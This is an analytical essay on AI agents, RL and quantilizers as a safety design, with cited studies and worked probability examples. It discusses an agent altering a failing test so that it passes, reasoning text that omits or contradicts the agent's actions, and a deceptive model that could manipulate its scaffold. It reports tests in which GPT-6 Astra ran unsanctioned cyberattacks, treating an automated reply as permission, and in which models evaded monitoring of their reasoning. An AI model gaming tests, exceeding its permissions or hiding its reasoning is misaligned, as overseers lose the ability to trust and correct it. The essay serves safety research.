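The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is stronger for agents that take many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a ReAct agent to answer questions with a search tool. They used the same 200 problems for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning on worked examples. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each agent solved at least once in 64 runs.

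| Type of problem | Starting model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last type, reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The contrast with fine-tuning is clearer, with nine problems solvable only by the reinforcement-learning agent and one only by the fine-tuned agent.

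Imitation doesn't always reduce coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had higher coverage than its starting model at every number of samples. Zhai and colleagues instead used examples from the dataset's own annotations, which may teach one standard way of searching.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of runs grew, in tasks that included programming and database queries. The training mainly improved recovery from errors, not the choice of action at each step. When both models started from the same state, the trained model's actions were better in 46.8% of states in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. After a deliberate mistake, these shares rose to 67.3% and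 65.7%.

The gains therefore depend on having enough steps to recover from mistakes. Under a tight step limit, the trained agents' advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. An agent that can make permanent changes, such as deleting records, benefits less from this kind of improvement because it can't recover from some of its mistakes.

Recovery also helps explain how an agent can succeed at new tasks without learning any new actions. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps and training raises the chance of each from 50% to 80%. Every step was already common in the proposal distribution before training, but the chance of getting all 20 right in one run rises from about one in a million to 1.2%. With 256 runs, coverage rises from 0.02% to about 95%, which looks like a new ability on a benchmark.

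Zhu and colleagues measured something similar on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The starting model gave the trained model's actions probabilities not much lower than those of its own actions. Over complete successful runs, however, the trained model was up to about $10^{99}$ times as likely as the starting model to produce the same text (a log ratio of about 228). This ratio exaggerates how new the plans are because it depends on the exact wording of every thought and action, and the starting model could have written the same plan in a huge number of other ways.

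### Search inside one output

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long text before they answer, in which they may list several options, test one, find a fault and go back to another. The scaffold usually receives one answer or tool call at the end, so the model can search among several options even when the scaffold receives only one candidate.

Reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more reliable but doesn't create all of it. Yue and colleagues drew 2,048 samples from a base model on the hardest problems of a maths contest. The correct samples tended to be long and included passages in which the model checked its own work.

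The agent therefore considers more plans than the scaffold compares. Suppose a reasoning model lists all four plans from the failing-test example in every run. If it then picks the plan most likely to pass the test, the agent always executes D. If it rejects any plan that changes a test, the agent executes A. The scaffold logs one candidate per run in both cases. A developer who counted only those candidates would conclude that the second agent had never generated D.

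Training on checkable rewards usually scores only the final answer, so it strengthens whatever way of listing and rejecting options most often ends in a passing test, including one that argues for option D. The rule for selecting a plan is then part of the model's learned probabilities, so a developer can't change it by editing the scaffold's selection code.

The written reasoning shows some of these options, but it isn't a complete record. Yue and colleagues found a valid written solution for only four of six of the hardest contest problems that their trained model solved. The other two answers may have been lucky guesses, or the text may have left out the reasoning that produced them. Bouzenia and Pradel found that coding agents' actions can also contradict the thoughts before them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning improved arithmetic by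 changing the model's output probabilities, with little change to its internal representations of errors.

Each text is also only one sample. If D appears in 30% of a model's reasoning texts, a developer who reads one text has a 30% chance of seeing it, and reading ten from the same prompt raises that chance to 97%. Reading more texts can't reveal an option that affects the choice without appearing in writing.

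## Whether proposals learned from human text limit the plans an agent pursues

Language models learn their initial probabilities from text that people wrote, and for most tasks people rarely write plans that are harmful or very strange. This suggests that agents built on such models will mostly carry out ordinary plans, even when their scorers are poor. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

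- A model trained on human text proposes each kind of plan about as often as people would write it.
- For a given task, people seldom write harmful or very strange plans.
- Choosing among a few samples makes any kind of plan only a few times more likely than it is in a single draw.
- Harmful and strange plans therefore stay rare among the plans that the agent executes.

Suppose people would write a harmful plan for some task once in a million attempts, and a model proposes one equally often. An agent that picks the best of 100 candidates then executes a harmful plan at most once in 10,000 runs, even if the scorer always ranks it highest, because a single choice among n independent draws can make a harmful plan at most n times as likely. The argument is weaker when an agent makes many choices in a row, or when its model no longer proposes what people would write.

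### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced an agent design based on similar reasoning, the quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at that AI safety institute. Her paper appeared in 2016. A quantilizer needs three things: a base distribution $P$ that the developer trusts, a score for each plan, and a fraction $q$. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer sorts plans by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share $q$ of $P$, and draws one of these at random in proportion to $P$:

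$$Q(y)=\begin{cases}P(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ scores above the threshold,}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ scores below it.}\end{cases}$$

A plan exactly on the threshold gets the remaining probability. If several plans tie at the threshold, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides that probability among them in proportion to $P$.

In the failing-test example with $q=0.1$, the top 10% consists of plan D's full 1% probability and 9 of plan A's 70 percentage points. The quantilizer therefore alters the test 10% of the time and repairs the function the other 90%. Best-of-10 alters the test 9.6% of the time.

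Let $h(y)\ge 0$ be the harm that plan $y$ does. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$, so

$$\mathbb E_{Q}[h]=\sum_y Q(y)\,h(y)\;\le\;\sum_y \frac{P(y)}{q}\,h(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{P}[h].$$

With $q=0.1$, expected harm is at most 10 times its value under the base distribution. If D does one unit of harm and the other plans do none, expected harm rises from 0.01 to 0.1, which is the limit.

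Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. Suppose the developer knows only that the expected harm under $P$ is small. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the plan whose probability the rule has multiplied the most, so the guarantee holds only if no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. The average score is then highest when the best plans get as much probability as this cap allows, which is how a quantilizer assigns it. Best-of-n with $n=1/q$ stays within the same cap but doesn't use it fully. If candidates never tie, a 0.1-quantilizer's choice beats 95% of single draws on average, and the best of 10 beats 91%.

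| q | Quantilizer: chance of D | Average true value | Best of 1/q: chance of D | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.83 | 1% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.88 | 2.0% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.81 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.45 | 39.5% | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 63.4% | 0.33 |

The best setting here is $q=0.71$, which keeps all of A and drops B and C, giving an average true value of 0.89. A developer would need to know the true values to find this setting.

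A scaffold can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 candidates, scoring them and picking one of the top 100 at random. Drawing more candidates gives a more precise estimate of the top-10% threshold but doesn't make D more likely, as with pessimistic sampling.

MIRI presents quantilization as a way to formalize the idea of an agent that settles for a good enough result. Critics of that idea object that such an agent might build a second agent that maximizes the score, since this would also produce a good enough result. A quantilizer that samples from actions people take would rarely build such an agent if people rarely do.

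### How far a developer can trust the base distribution

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and a language model differs from a trusted person in several ways.

People often write about actions they wouldn't take. Human text includes crime novels, descriptions of computer attacks and jokes about deleting failing tests. A model trained on it learns how often people write about such actions, which can be very different from how often they take them. The prompt can shift the model towards writing like a careful, honest author. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggests a prompt that introduces the author as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. He notes that the model may still write as someone who only thinks of themselves as good.

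For the argument to hold, harmful plans must also be rare as a group. If each of 1,000 harmful plans has a probability of one in 100,000, the model proposes one of them 1% of the time.

Developers would find it hard to confirm by sampling that such plans are rare enough. If a developer reads 1,000 proposals and finds no harmful one, the true rate could still be 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could then execute a harmful plan up to 30% of the time. Sampling works even less well for plans that are very rare but very harmful. A plan with a probability of one in a billion that does a billion units of harm adds one unit to expected harm under $P$, and no realistic number of samples would reveal it. One commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that the guarantee needs a limit on the hidden harm each plan can do, and Jermyn replied that he doubted there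 were useful limits.

Common human mistakes are a separate problem. *When to use quantilization* argues that developers may forget to penalise some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Suppose programmers altered the test in 20% of cases and still got full marks. A 0.1-quantilizer would then alter the test every time, because those cases alone would fill the top 10%.

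Post-training can also greatly narrow the proposals. If a model gives one plan a probability of 99%, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses that plan at least 90% of the time. This is reassuring if the plan is good, but it leaves the scaffold little to select from.

### Situations that people have never written about

A model has to assign probabilities even where it has no relevant examples. Suppose a programmer would never alter a test, and the model gives that action, D, a probability of 1% but otherwise matches the programmer. The KL divergence of the programmer's distribution from the model's is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure of training success. Ten times the programmer's expected harm is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer built on the model chooses D 10% of the time. The bound limits harm relative to the model, and the model's small errors may be the source of the harm.

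Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this problem can persist even with an ideal predictor and a great deal of data. Their predictor considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program can express, and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Take any program that predicts how people act.
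2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened before. After that event, it predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program needs only $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a search for suitable actions. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first program.
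4. Both programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data changes this ratio.

When the event happens, the predictor still gives a share of about $2^{-\Delta}$ to reward-seeking behaviour that perhaps no person has ever shown. For $\Delta=20$, this is about one in a million.

At that rate, best-of-100 sampling would still rarely select such behaviour, but reinforcement learning can make it much more likely. A KL penalty may not prevent this, because switching completely to the reward-seeking behaviour adds at most $\ln 2^{20}$, about 14 nats, to the divergence. This limit doesn't grow with the number of actions that follow, but the total reward from them can.

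More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run this ideal predictor, and a neural network may generalise differently. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports this part of the argument, but doesn't show that the behaviour with the highest reward is usually simple.

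As a remedy, they propose a system that imitates people and asks for help when it is uncertain. In the failing-test example, this system would choose plan C in unfamiliar situations. Its exact version is also impossible to compute, so they could not test it.

A plan can be new even when each of its steps is familiar, so human text doesn't set a clear limit on how novel a plan can be. In late 2026, two OpenAI models solved a simulated network by devising techniques for problems they met along the way, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

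### How the bound grows over many steps

The factor $1/q$ applies to a single choice. Suppose again that D consists of opening the test file for editing and then removing the check, each with a probability of 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks whole plans raises the probability of D from 1% to 10%. If it chooses each step separately and the scorer ranks both steps of D highest, it chooses D every time, because each step fills the top 10% exactly.

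A scaffold that quantilizes at each of $T$ steps can make a sequence up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as it would be without selection. For five steps with $q=0.1$, the factor is 100,000. To keep the factor at 10 over 20 steps, the scaffold would have to use $q=10^{-1/20}$, or about 0.89, at each step. It would then discard only the lowest-scoring 11% of proposals each time.

The total harm grows more slowly if the harms of different steps simply add up and earlier choices don't affect later ones. Expected harm then stays within $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, which can still be a lot over a long run. With a 1% chance of D at each of 50 steps, an agent that takes one sample per step alters a test 0.5 times on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer does so 5 times. The chance of at least one alteration is 39.5% for the first agent and 99.5% for the quantilizer.

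MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decision problems with many steps and a fixed set of states and actions, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This extension generalises an approach that assumes the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. A coding agent could easily violate that assumption, since altering a test does much more harm if the agent later releases the untested code.

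Training a model on the selected plans compounds the selection, as it does for best-of-n. If a model perfectly imitates a 0.1-quantilizer, applying another 0.1-quantilizer to it is equivalent to applying a 0.01-quantilizer to the original model, so the agent always chooses D.

### Can selection add ability without adding danger?

Jermyn argues that quantilizers offer little advantage over the model they sample from. If a scaffold draws one plan from a model that imitates good people, the agent is about as safe as a good person and no more capable. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a quantum chemistry problem that people can't, because both outcomes are rare under the base distribution. A smaller $q$ makes both more likely.

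He describes two dangers in the rare samples. If sampled enough times, a model that imitates a biologist might imitate one far more capable than any likely to exist, whose inventions could also do more damage. The model could also imitate something unlike a person, such as a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good biologist, and its plan might score very well.

Selection by sampling also needs twice as many draws each time $q$ is halved, so 10 halvings take about 1,000 draws and 20 take about a million. Jermyn doubts that sampling can compete with training a larger model for longer.

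One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't sample from a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. This is a fair defence of the design, because an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest score has no limit on how strange its choice can be.

Whether danger grows as fast as ability depends on how common dangerous plans are compared with useful ones. Suppose the model writes an excellent plan once in 1,000 draws and a dangerous plan, which scores even higher, once in a million. A scaffold that draws 1,000 candidates finds an excellent plan 63% of the time and a dangerous one only 0.1% of the time. If dangerous plans also appeared once in 1,000 draws, the scaffold would choose one 63% of the time. The quantilizer bound is the same for useful and dangerous plans, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

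A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion about a scaffold that would have a model write thousands of high-level plans, rate their feasibility, break each plan into steps and rate them again. One participant found it plausible that such a limited search would give good results and avoid disasters, but saw no strong reason to expect it, since the best 1,000 plans might be good enough to outperform people and therefore to be dangerous. Another thought it mattered more whether the process that wrote the plans was trying to deceive the user. If it wasn't, simple safeguards such as asking the model whether a plan is safe could be enough.

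Such a question adds a second scorer, but a model that had written a deceptive plan might also approve it.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is more pessimistic and argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves, not in whatever generates them. It imagines a plan drawn at random from all plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about this plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a way to run fast emulations of human brains. It claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

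The claim about plans drawn at random from all possible plans doesn't apply directly to an agent whose proposals come from a language model. For ordinary work such as fixing a bug, people have written many harmless plans that succeed, so useful plans should greatly outnumber dangerous ones. For a goal that nobody has achieved, the model has no successful human plans to imitate. It might combine familiar, harmless steps into a new plan, or many of the few proposals that work might have terrible side effects. Neither the quantilizer bound nor the imagined random draw shows which is more likely.

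### What a measured rate can tell us

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. With its safeguard classifiers off, Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

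A rate of 29.2% contradicts the argument's conclusion for this model in these conditions, because harmful plans that nobody requested were not rare among those the agent executed. The rate doesn't show which premise failed. Post-training may have made such plans more likely, or the setting may have resembled human writing about computer attacks. The length of the runs could also explain much of the rate. If a run offered 100 independent opportunities for such a plan, a chance of about 0.35% at each would produce 29.2% overall.

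Differences between models are slightly more informative. Help Net Security reports no completed attacks for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. If all three models learned from broadly similar human text, that text alone can't explain the differences. But a completed attack requires skill as well as a proposal, so a weaker model might propose attacks just as often but fail to complete them.

We also can't use these numbers to test the bound, which compares an agent with its base distribution. To test it, we would need to know how often a base model or a person attempts the same thing in the same setting, as well as the rates with and without selection among samples.

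The rates also do not predict what happens in ordinary use. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to block such attacks. The models' ranking depends on the test, too. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

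### Plans that people can read

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini offer a different reason for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They discuss agents whose scaffolds store goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. Developers can state such an agent's goal in words instead of designing a reward that captures it. People can also read the agent's plans and predict its behaviour from its goals and beliefs, much as they would a person's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this makes agents easier to align with human intentions and lowers the risk of losing control of them.

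If an agent wrote down a plan to alter the test, someone could read it and stop the agent. This argument holds even if harmful proposals are common, as long as the text describes what the agent will actually do.

In an online discussion of their argument, a critic predicted that developers would train the underlying models with reinforcement learning to make agents more powerful. This could produce effective but unexpected actions, like move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion. It could also make the model's text harder for people to understand. Alternatively, a larger model might do most of the dangerous planning internally, infer what kind of scaffold it was running in, and write whatever text would make the scaffold carry out the plan.

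The defence was that a model in such an agent receives separate prompts, doesn't know that its answers control anything, and retains nothing between calls. To pursue a secret plan, it would have to realise that it was part of an agent, work out how to manipulate the scaffold, and store the plan in the agent's memory without anyone noticing.

The critic replied that a model could often guess its situation from the prompt. For example, a list of failed attempts at a problem would suggest that a program was calling the model in a loop. The model also wouldn't need to store a secret plan if similar prompts led it to work out the same plan each time.

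Evidence from current agents supports the critic on several of these points. Codex CLI's prompt lists the model's tools and permissions, so the model doesn't have to guess that it is part of an agent. Developers also now routinely train models with reinforcement learning. In AISI's tests, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

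AISI could find this step in the model's written reasoning, so the same example also shows why readable text is still useful. It is uncertain how long that will last. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to do so. It saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and suggested that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.
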